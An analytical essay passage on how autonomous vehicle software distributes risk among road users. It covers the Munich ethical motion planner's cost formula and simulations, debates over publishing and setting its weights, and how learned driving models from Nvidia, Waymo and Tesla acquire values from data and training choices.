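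If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist riding at 20 km/h in the same direction, their relative speed at impact is 30 km/h. If the cyclist and her bicycle together weigh 100 kg, her speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h, so she suffers nearly all the harm.

The model leaves out age, sex and property damage. It also leaves out helmets and safety ratings, so the planner cannot target people for having them. This is partly because the information is unavailable. Geisslinger (2024) points out in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* that a vehicle has no data on how many people are in another car or what safety equipment that car has. If cars began to transmit this information to each other, engineers would have to decide whether to use it.

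### The cost formula

The planner combines four principles in one formula:

J_risk = w_B × (J_B − J_R) + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M.

J_risk is the total risk cost of path u, and w_B, w_E and w_M are weights that someone has to set. With n road users, the four terms are as follows.

| Term | Principle | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| J_B | Bayes: keep the overall risk low | Add everyone's risk R_i and divide by n |
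| J_E | Equality: keep risks similar | Take the difference in risk between every two people and average the differences |
| J_M | Maximin: protect the worst-off | Take the largest harm H_i, whatever its probability, and raise it to the power γ |
| J_R | Responsibility: count less of the risk to people who created it | Multiply each R_i by r_i, add the results and divide by n |

The exponent γ is at least 1 and keeps the maximin term, which ignores probability, from swamping the others. The number r_i is the person's share of responsibility, from 0 up to but never reaching 1. (The preprint's formula for J_R omits the division by n, but its statement that an r_i of 1 would cancel all of a person's risk in the Bayes term requires it.)

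Any one of the first three principles can give strange results if a planner uses it alone. Geisslinger illustrates this with three choices between options A and B, each affecting two people. The table lists the harm to each person and its probability. The last two columns show the formula's results with every weight and γ set to 1, assuming nobody is responsible.

| Option A | Option B | Only principle that favours A | Cost of A | Cost of B |
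|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 at 50%; no risk | 0.6 at 50%; 0.6 at 50% | Bayes | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 at 100%; 1.0 at 100% | 0.1 at 10%; no risk | Equality | 2.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 at 100%; 0.5 at 100% | 1.0 at 50%; 1.0 at 50% | Maximin | 1.25 | 1.50 |

Geisslinger suggests that many people would find B the intuitive choice each time. The combined formula picks B in the first two cases but A in the third, because with equal weights the maximin principle still outweighs the other two. To get B in all three, an engineer would have to lower w_M below 0.375. An engineer who combines the principles therefore still has to decide between them, by choosing the weights.

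The responsibility term is the most controversial. If a pedestrian runs into the road illegally and the planner assigns her an r_i of 0.5, the Bayes term counts only half of her risk. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. They also give every motor vehicle a small share of responsibility, because its mass endangers others, and they hold the driver behind responsible for a rear-end collision. Since r_i never reaches 1, the car always gives some weight to the risk of the person at fault. But they concede the car cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

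In ordinary driving, the planner adds J_risk to the penalties for delay and discomfort. It considers only paths whose risk stays below a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, the car stays behind. If every path exceeds it, the planner ignores delay and comfort and chooses by J_risk alone.

Geisslinger and colleagues think society should set the limit, and do not propose a value themselves. They suggest the present safety of human drivers as an initial guide, though people may expect a machine to be much safer. A limit on the risk of each manoeuvre does not cap the total number of injuries. If the limit were a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury, a fleet that made 100 million manoeuvres just below it would cause about 100 serious injuries.

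### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner, with equal weights, through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some were recorded from real traffic, and others were dangerous situations that researchers had designed. The team compared their planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own vehicle, and a standard planner, which did not account for risk.

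Most of the risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest for each group. Both planners that considered risk were safer for everyone than the standard one. The ethical planner exposed its own vehicle to only slightly more risk than the selfish planner did, and it exposed people outside the vehicle to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

In the simulated accidents, the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, even though the estimated risks had differed. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but until there is more data, the claim that the ethical planner protects cyclists depends on the planner's own risk estimates. The other road users also followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so the researchers left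 the responsibility principle out of the test. TUM (2023) announced plans to try the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

The planner also provoked a debate among ethicists, which included Kirchmair and Paulo's *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). One objection is that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. The conflict alone is not a serious fault, since people who care about both total risk and equality face it too. The point about context is stronger, because the maximin principle comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it to judge the basic institutions of a society, and his arguments do not obviously apply to changing lanes.

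### Later planners

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the vehicle's own point of view. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes another car through the other driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The planner has the self-driving car's exact intended path, but the other driver may not have seen the car. The manoeuvre is more uncertain, and therefore riskier, from her perspective.

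Their planner calculates the risk to the car and the risk as each other road user would estimate it. Its "egoistic" mode minimises only the first, its "altruistic" mode only the second, and its "collective" mode the average of the two. They simulated 683 scenarios and varied how well the other drivers could predict the car. Compared with the egoistic mode, the collective mode raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic mode did worst overall because it put the car in considerable danger without protecting the others much better.

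These figures support the idea that a little consideration can do a lot of good, but the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and those drivers did not react to the car. The collective mode also has no term for equality. It adds up the risks on both sides of each possible collision, so it resembles the Bayes principle with better information and could still leave one person in much more danger than everyone else.

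In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) use a similar measure of risk to train a driving program. The program learns by trial and error to make good progress, while a constraint keeps its accumulated risk to all road users below a threshold. Because dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, the training replays them more often. Li and Okhrin report that the program created less risk than the alternatives they tested and drove no worse. People write down the measure of risk and the threshold, but not how the car should respond to particular situations.

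Researchers disagree about whether any of this makes a car a moral agent. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, thinks companies create artificial moral agents when they program a vehicle to use ethical considerations explicitly. The Munich planner comes close to Moor's explicit ethical agent, since equality and protection of the worst-off appear in it as separate terms. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) rejects simulating human moral reasoning and requires only that a machine's decisions match the moral expectations of its users or of society. An engineer could accept that view and still use the Munich formula, merely as a way to produce acceptable driving.

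### The case for writing choices down

If a company publishes its principles and weights, regulators, cyclists and rival engineers can examine them before anyone gets hurt. The Munich team released its code as open source and explained every term, which allowed Tolksdorf and colleagues to identify something the team had left out. Outsiders could not have done this with a planner whose treatment of other people was a side effect of thousands of unpublished settings.

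Crash records are a poor substitute for inspection. Manufacturers have an incentive to protect their customers at other people's expense, and Goodall warned in 2014 that such a bias, hidden in a neural network, might show up only in long-term crash trends. Waymo's taxis, for example, had nine injury crashes with cyclists in 271 million miles. A bias that increased that number by a fifth would have added about two crashes, too few to distinguish from chance.

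Writing the choices down also gives people something specific to dispute. A cyclists' group can object to a low weight on equality, or a bus company to a long delay, without first proving that anyone intended to harm them. After a crash, investigators can trace the calculation and change the number that caused the problem.

Goodall wanted developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists to agree on open standards, starting with rules that hardly anyone disputes: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable people deserve protection first. If the rules conflicted or did not cover a situation, the car would brake and try to evade a collision. Such standards would rule out some choices of weights in the Munich formula, but would not settle which weights to use.

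### The case against

Many people find it worse to select a victim than to build a car that happens to endanger some people more than others. If a car hits a motorcyclist because he was wearing a helmet, he has a complaint that the victim of an ordinary skid does not. This is a good reason to reject rules that select victims, but not to reject written rules in general. The principles that Ford's engineers worked out with Gerdes are also written down, and they forbid the car to swerve into an uninvolved person, no matter how many people that would save.

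Manufacturers may worry more about their legal exposure. If a company's files contain a weight that implies a low value for a human life, a bereaved family's lawyer will read it out in court. The easiest way to avoid this is never to work out the figure. But that protects the company only as long as courts treat ignorance more leniently than a considered decision, and investigators may find the choice anyway, as they found Uber's one-second braking delay after the crash in Tempe. A regulator could reduce the problem by approving a range of weights and treating compliance as evidence of due care, but companies could then use that approval to defend bad weights.

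The numbers may also look more exact than they are. Because of the shape of its curve, the Munich harm model gives a small positive harm even for a collision in which nobody's speed changes. That error hardly matters, but larger ones could. If one path scores 0.0100 and another 0.0098, the planner will choose the second, even though the estimates behind both could easily be wrong by a third. Leaving ethics out would not make the planner's estimates any less uncertain. Engineers could instead treat scores within the margin of error as ties and break them on other grounds, such as which path other drivers could predict more easily.

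Adjustable settings can be abused. Bicycle Network, an Australian cycling organisation, welcomed the Munich planner in *the bike friendly algorithm arrives politely* (2023) but noted that a manufacturer could reverse the planner's priorities and sell the most selfish car on the market. The selfish planner in the Munich simulations shows that engineers can easily build such a car. But they could also build one without a published formula, and its selfishness would then be harder to detect. The risk of abuse is therefore a better argument for controlling who may change the settings than for keeping them secret.

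### Who should choose the setting?

Goodall borrows questions to ask about any risk from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, including whether the people exposed to it benefit from it, whether they have any say in it, and whether the person making the decision profits from exposing others. A cyclist gains nothing from being overtaken by a car and has no influence over its software, while the manufacturer profits from selling a faster trip. On these grounds, the manufacturer should not choose the weights alone.

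Letting each owner choose would not solve this. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported surveys in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people outside. Respondents wanted others to buy such cars but preferred to ride in ones that would always protect their passengers. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring the sacrifice, and were less willing to buy a car under such a law. The surveys are weak evidence of what customers would do, because respondents were imagining extreme dilemmas in cars they could not yet buy. Still, the results suggest that many owners would set their cars to protect themselves.

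The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that this would leave people worse off by their own standards, and that the state should therefore impose one setting on everybody. Their argument relies on the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone would do better if nobody acted selfishly. As an invented example, suppose a selfish setting lowers its owner's yearly risk by 2 units, and everyone else's selfish settings together raise it by 5. The table shows one owner's risk, starting from 10.

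| | Everyone else is considerate | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| This owner is considerate | 10 | 15 |
| This owner is selfish | 8 | 13 |

In either column, the owner's risk is 2 units lower if they are selfish. If all owners reason this way, each ends up with a risk of 13. A compulsory setting can lower everyone's risk to 10, which no owner can do alone.

The argument works best if people are alike. Other people's selfishness might add only 1 unit of risk for someone who never walks or cycles and always rides in a heavy car. Her risk would then be 9 if everyone were selfish and 10 if everyone were considerate, so a compulsory considerate setting would not be in her interest. But she does better without it only because other people bear the danger, so her loss is a weak reason to reject the setting.

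A more serious gap is that the prisoner's dilemma supports having a common setting, but not any particular one. Gogoll and Müller favour minimising harm, which would have the car hit the motorcyclist with the helmet. Many other settings would also leave everyone in the example better off than if everyone chose a selfish one, so people would still have to choose among them on grounds of fairness.

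A compulsory setting could also lead to more deaths if it put people off self-driving cars. Suppose that selfish cars cut deaths by 80% for each driver who switches, that considerate ones cut them by 85%, and that half of all drivers would switch to selfish cars. Considerate cars would then save more lives only if at least 47% of drivers still switched, so a drop of about three percentage points would cancel their advantage. This example is about private buyers, though. Robotaxi passengers don't choose the planner's weights, and they may care more about the fare.

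Geisslinger and colleagues leave the question partly open. They say that different cultures or individuals may want different weights and that users should have some choice, but also that all road users should agree on the settings. These aims conflict when one person's choice endangers another. Geisslinger's thesis includes a survey for deriving weights from people's answers about situations that don't involve them, an idea he takes from Rawls. This approach should reduce selfish answers, but the survey, like the Moral Machine experiment, doesn't give anyone the authority to impose the average answer on everyone else.

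In *Enter Technico*, a review of Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's book on moral dilemmas and self-driving cars, Hölzer (2025) reports that they insist the public has to decide whom the cars should save. A legislature is better placed than a manufacturer to decide for people who will never own the car, though it would probably need engineers to explain how each weight affects the car's behavior in traffic.

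A compulsory setting need not cover everything. An owner who accepts a later arrival for a smoother ride mostly affects herself, so the law can leave that choice to her. The law could also set a minimum level of consideration for others and let owners go beyond it. An owner could then choose to have her car take on more risk to protect pedestrians, although any children in the back seat would share that risk without having agreed to it.

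## Does the argument hold for vehicles that learn to drive from data?

An engineer can look up how much weight a motion planner's cost function gives to a cyclist's safety. An end-to-end driving model may have no such weight. It turns camera images into a path using millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose one by one. The company can therefore claim that no one there decided how close the car should drive to a cyclist.

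One reason for the change to such models was that values are hard to write down. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, as saying that separate modules had been easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla scrapped its old code in favour of an end-to-end design. Wayve, a British company, also trains a single network for the whole driving task. Elluswamy's remark counts against the view that driving software contains no values. If engineers could not write values into the code, a network that drives acceptably must have got them from somewhere else.

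### How a model learns to drive

Engineers commonly train these models in two steps, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). The first is imitation learning, in which the network predicts from a car's sensor recordings where the human driver went next, and training adjusts it to reduce the error. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the network proposes paths, a formula or another program scores them, and training makes high-scoring paths more likely. This step concentrates on rare and dangerous situations, which ordinary recordings seldom contain.

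Nvidia described its own version in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model takes in two seconds of driving, predicts the next six, and writes a short explanation of what it is doing. Nvidia collected 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries, and made a smaller set of 700,000 clips with explanations. People wrote some of these explanations, and language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the rest.

In the second step, Nvidia rewarded the model for good explanations, for explanations that matched its manoeuvres, and for good paths. In simplified form, the score for a path depends on

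penalty = a × (distance from the recorded driver's path)² + b × collision + c × jerk.

Collision is 1 if the path hits something and 0 if it doesn't, and jerk measures how abruptly the acceleration changes. Someone has to set the weights a, b and c, as in a motion planner's cost function, but this formula is used only during training, and the finished car drives without it.

In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the model left the road 35% less often than a version that produced only paths, and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. Nvidia also tested it on city streets.

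Waymo's design keeps more of the parts separate. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver that proposes paths, a Simulator in which it practises, and a Critic that judges its driving. The Driver receives rewards and penalties in simulation. The Critic also searches records of real trips for poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives for the Driver to learn from.

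Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that a separate validation layer in the car also checks the Driver's paths against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision. The layer itself uses AI, but people still specified limits for it to enforce. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that rivals take a risk by relying on a single end-to-end system, because even the best models hallucinate. He was criticising competitors, but a separate check does give a company one place where it can state a rule and expect the car to follow it.

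### Which drivers, and which clips?

A model that learns by imitation drives like the people in its recordings. Suppose ten drivers pass a cyclist, four of them at 0.8 metres, four at 1.2 and two at 1.6. A model that copied the drivers would pass at 0.8 metres about four times in ten, and one that learned their average would pass at 1.12 metres. Without writing any instruction for the car, an engineer could give cyclists more room by removing every clip with a gap of less than a metre. The first model would then no longer pass at 0.8 metres, and the second would pass at 1.33 metres.

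Nvidia has such a filter, in which people discard a clip before labelling it if the driving is illegal or unsafe. That rules out a driver who runs a red light, but a driver who passes a cyclist closely without touching her is a harder case. Whoever writes the labellers' guidelines, or lets each labeller decide, helps determine how the car will treat cyclists.

The scoring can then penalise the model for departing from the recorded driver's habits. Suppose the driver in a clip passed a cyclist at 0.8 metres and the model proposes 1.5. Neither path hits her, and both are equally smooth. The model's squared distance from the driver's path at that point is 0.7² = 0.49, so it gets a penalty for leaving her more room. Another AI model similarly marks each explanation from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the one attached to the clip, and gives only 1 to an explanation that contradicts the recorded behaviour.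 If the recorded driver failed to give way and the labellers did not discard the clip, a model that explained why it was giving way would lose marks.

Nvidia could correct this by adding a penalty for closeness, but it would have to decide how large to make the penalty. The collision term involves a similar decision. Because that term is either 0 or 1, the formula penalises scratching a parked car as heavily as hitting a child, even if nobody at Nvidia believes the two are equally bad.

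When a human takes over from a self-driving car, the recording shows both the car's mistake and the correction, which makes it useful for training. But *Improving While Deployed* (2026) warns that supervising drivers often take over late, and a model that copies them directly may learn to respond late too. The researchers moved the corrections earlier, scored these and other possible paths, and trained the model on the higher-scoring ones. At 50 km/h, reacting one second earlier gives a car another 14 metres to slow down. But reacting earlier may also make the car brake for people who were never going to step into the road, so someone has to choose how much earlier it should react.

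Some models learn to drive by imitating a program instead of people. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) used a simulator in which the "expert" is a program that drives by hand-written rules and has information the learning model lacks. The model learns from examples of the program following these rules, and anyone who inspected only the model would not find the rules.

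Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its human-driven mileage. As a company learns more from its own cars, the habits of human drivers matter less and the company's standard for judging a drive matters more. Waymo tunes its Critic to evaluate drives for safety, compliance with the law, smooth progress and comfortable braking. These goals can conflict, for example when a car must brake hard to stop for a pedestrian.

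### Roff's account

Heather Roff anticipated much of this in a 2018 essay for Brookings. She expected self-driving vehicles to use a "partially observed Markov decision process" (POMDP), a way of choosing a series of actions when the decision-maker cannot see everything that matters.

A car in a POMDP never knows the exact state of the road. It has a belief, which is a probability for each state the road might be in, and it updates the belief whenever its sensors deliver something new. Each action changes the situation and brings a reward or a cost. The car needs a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every belief, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over time. In symbols, the value of a belief b is

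V(b) = the highest value, over all actions a, of R(b, a) + γ × expected V(b′).

R is the immediate reward, b′ is the car's belief after it acts and observes again, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Roff's example is a tired academic with a paper to finish. A nap has the higher immediate reward, but she will sleep more in total if she drinks a coffee, finishes the paper and goes to bed early.

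Suppose a van hides part of a crosswalk, and the car estimates a 2% chance that someone is about to step out. Slowing down carries a penalty of 2 points for the delay, but lets the car see past the van in time to stop. Keeping its speed carries no penalty unless someone steps out. If engineers set the penalty for hitting a person at 50, the expected penalty for keeping speed is 0.02 × 50 = 1, which is less than 2, so the car does not slow down. If they set it at 500, the expected penalty is 10, so the car slows down. The probability is the same in both cases, and the calculation gives the best policy for whichever penalty the engineers choose.

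Roff concludes that the rewards and objectives matter more than any trolley case. To train a car for trolley cases, engineers would have to run it through them hundreds or thousands of times and mark one answer as right each time, so they would already need to know the answer. She thinks it is absurd to say that a car has a moral duty not to kill anyone, but reasonable to question the engineers who chose its objectives. She adds that engineers also make a value judgment when they choose a method for trading off objectives, such as saving energy and keeping passengers comfortable.

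Roff's account fits reinforcement learning better than imitation learning. A network that only copies drivers does not have to calculate the value of anything, and its makers may never set a penalty for hitting a person. Its values then come from which drivers and clips they choose, a choice that Roff's mathematics does not cover. But she was right that the important choices would come before the car was on the road and would concern ordinary driving.

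### Crosswalks and assertive driving

In 2024 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed Waymo's taxis at a crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. He would step into the crosswalk, look at the approaching car and see whether it stopped. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (2024) reports that more than a dozen failed to stop for him in a week. Waymo answered that its software predicts whether a pedestrian will cross. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, the company said that forward motion is one sign that a pedestrian will cross, and that a car might not stop if the cars next to it were not giving way. Fowler objected that California law requires drivers to stop for anyone in a crosswalk.

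This example involves only one man at one crosswalk, and a person who steps off the kerb and then stands still is a difficult case for software that looks for forward motion. The example also doesn't show where the behaviour came from. The cars may have learned it from human drivers, many of whom keep going when cars in the next lane do, or Waymo may have wanted to avoid stopping where other drivers wouldn't expect it. Either way, the pedestrian has to show that she means to cross before the car gives way, which puts her at risk if the car misreads her.

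A later change provides better evidence about intentions. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, describes San Franciscans who noticed that the once timid taxis had begun to change lanes in tunnels and accelerate the moment a light turned green. One man was still in a crosswalk when a Waymo started to accelerate behind him, as soon as he had cleared the front of the car. He guessed that the company had made its cars more aggressive. Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, confirmed that it had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding the service in a busy city, and that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive. Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, for example.

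Ludwick has a point, since a taxi that waits behind a truck for several minutes delays everyone behind it. One regular passenger told Bindley that this had happened to her and that she was now happy to take Waymos downtown. But she also said that they sometimes get closer to other cars than a human driver would. The passenger gets a quicker trip, but the man in the crosswalk has less time to react if something goes wrong. These are anecdotes, and Waymo's injury rate remains far below that of human drivers. Still, they show that a company can adjust how a vehicle that learned from data drives around other people, and that Waymo did so and gave its reason.

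Tesla lets its customers make a similar adjustment. In October 2025 it added a mode called "Mad Max" to its supervised driving software, with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing "Hurry" mode, according to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Some drivers reported that the mode could take their cars over the speed limit, and the federal regulator asked Tesla for information (Reuters, *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*, 2025). The regulator had already opened an investigation that month into 2.9 million Teslas after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes (Claims Journal, 2025). The OECD's incident monitor classed the mode as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported new harm from it.

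The regulator said that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle. That may be right about who has to obey the speed limit, but it does not settle whether Tesla should have offered Mad Max mode. Drivers can select it only because Tesla developed it, named it and decided how fast it would go. Tesla and the driver both made choices that affect people in the next lane, who had no say in them.

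### Who the cameras miss

Some unequal treatment is probably unintended. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors, networks that find people in camera images, on 8,311 street images from four collections. They had two people label the pedestrians by sex and age; one collection already had labels for skin tone. To keep the test fair, they counted only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden. A detector missed someone if none of the boxes it drew overlapped closely enough with the person's true position.

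The table gives the average share of pedestrians that the detectors missed.

| Group | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Across all the images, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Every detector did worse with children, and one of the most accurate missed 5% of adults but 26% of children. Li and colleagues think the main reason is that children take up less of the image. Women were harder to detect than men only at night, when the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors.

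On average, there was no significant difference by skin tone. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites Li and colleagues as finding that detectors miss people with darker skin more often, but the current version of Li and colleagues' paper does not support this. The 2024 paper also mentions an earlier study that found such a gap with other detectors, so the evidence on skin tone is mixed. The gap for children is much more consistent, appearing in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection.

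These figures are weak evidence of how often a car would hit a child. The test used single images from one camera, while a real car's cameras capture the same child many times a second, and Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar. The night figures for children come from only about 70 children. But a detector that takes longer to find a child leaves the car less time to brake, and a company that buys or builds a detector can check for this.

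Engineers also influence which people the car fails to detect when they choose a threshold. A detector gives each possible person a confidence score, and the car treats a shape as a person only if its score is above the threshold. Suppose adults typically score 0.9, children 0.6 and shadows 0.4. With a threshold of 0.7, the car will recognise most adults but miss many children. A threshold of 0.5 will catch most of the children, but because scores vary, some shadows will also pass and the car will sometimes brake for nothing. The lower threshold protects children but puts passengers and the drivers behind at some risk. Uber's engineers faced much the same choice when they delayed braking to avoid false alarms.

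Cars could also learn prejudice from human drivers, as Himmelreich feared. *Unyielding Bias* (Wolman, 2025) describes researchers at the University of Texas at Austin who are studying how a pedestrian's appearance affects the way people drive, and how automated vehicles might reproduce the pattern. It does not report finding this bias in any vehicle on the road.

### If nobody programmed it

A developer could accept all this and still say that nobody programmed the car to overlook children or to keep going at crosswalks. This defence challenges only the last step of the unavoidability argument, that the software or the people who wrote it have already answered the ethical question. It doesn't affect the first three steps, because a car that learned to drive from data divides risk just as a programmed one does.

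That step needs rewording, because nobody wrote this software's answers. But the car's makers are still responsible for them, as the landlord who never thought about fire exits was for the building. They chose which drivers the car would copy, and they could have checked what it learned and trained it differently. That control, together with a fair chance of finding out what the car does, is enough to make them responsible.

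There is strong evidence that companies can control how their cars drive. Waymo made its taxis more assertive, and Tesla offers several settings for how hurriedly its cars drive. A company that can make its cars more aggressive can presumably make them less so, but its control is imprecise. A change that teaches a car to get around delivery trucks sooner might also unintentionally make it start moving sooner behind pedestrians. An engineer can often work out what a new weight will do in a motion planner, but has to train a learned model to find out what a change will do.

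She can learn a lot about the car's behavior without understanding the network's internal workings. Suppose she runs a simulated crosswalk 1,000 times with an adult and 1,000 times with a child, changing nothing else, and the car stops for the adult 950 times and for the child 900 times. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 12 stops, so the gap of 50 is almost certainly real. If the company releases the car anyway, it has accepted the difference. It may have been negligent if it never ran the test, because researchers had already published evidence that detectors miss children more often than adults.

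Such tests are still necessary when a model explains its driving. *Alpamayo-R1*'s explanations refer to things like stop signs and other vehicles, and don't show how many seconds of delay the car would accept to protect a cyclist. During training, Nvidia rewarded the model when the manoeuvre it described matched the one it made, but this doesn't establish that the stated reason caused the manoeuvre. The explanations also contain no ethical principles, so on this evidence the model is not an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense.

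Roff is more lenient towards developers than her own argument requires. She says the developers of a learning car have "at best, mediated and distanced (if any) responsibility" for what it does, because it acts in real time in a world they cannot fully foresee. This is plausible for a single strange decision, such as a swerve caused by a combination of objects that no test had included. But the excuse gets weaker as a behaviour becomes more regular. If a car repeatedly passes people on the same crosswalk, its makers can measure that pattern and change it.

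Responsibility is harder to divide when several companies help build the model. A carmaker might buy a network from one firm, which used another firm's language model to label the clips and a third firm's to grade the explanations. None of these companies may have decided how the car would behave near children, but each still controls part of the process. The firm that trains the network can change the filter and the rewards, and the carmaker can test the result and refuse to sell it. If the law held the carmaker responsible for the finished car, the carmaker would have a reason to demand test results from its suppliers.

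Training a model does not prevent a company from stating principles either. Li and Okhrin's program learned to drive under a written limit on the risk to all road users, and a company could set a similar limit for children at crosswalks. It could also let the program learn how to treat them from the recordings. But once Fowler published his videos, Waymo knew what its cars were doing at his crosswalk and could no longer say the behaviour had simply emerged from the data.
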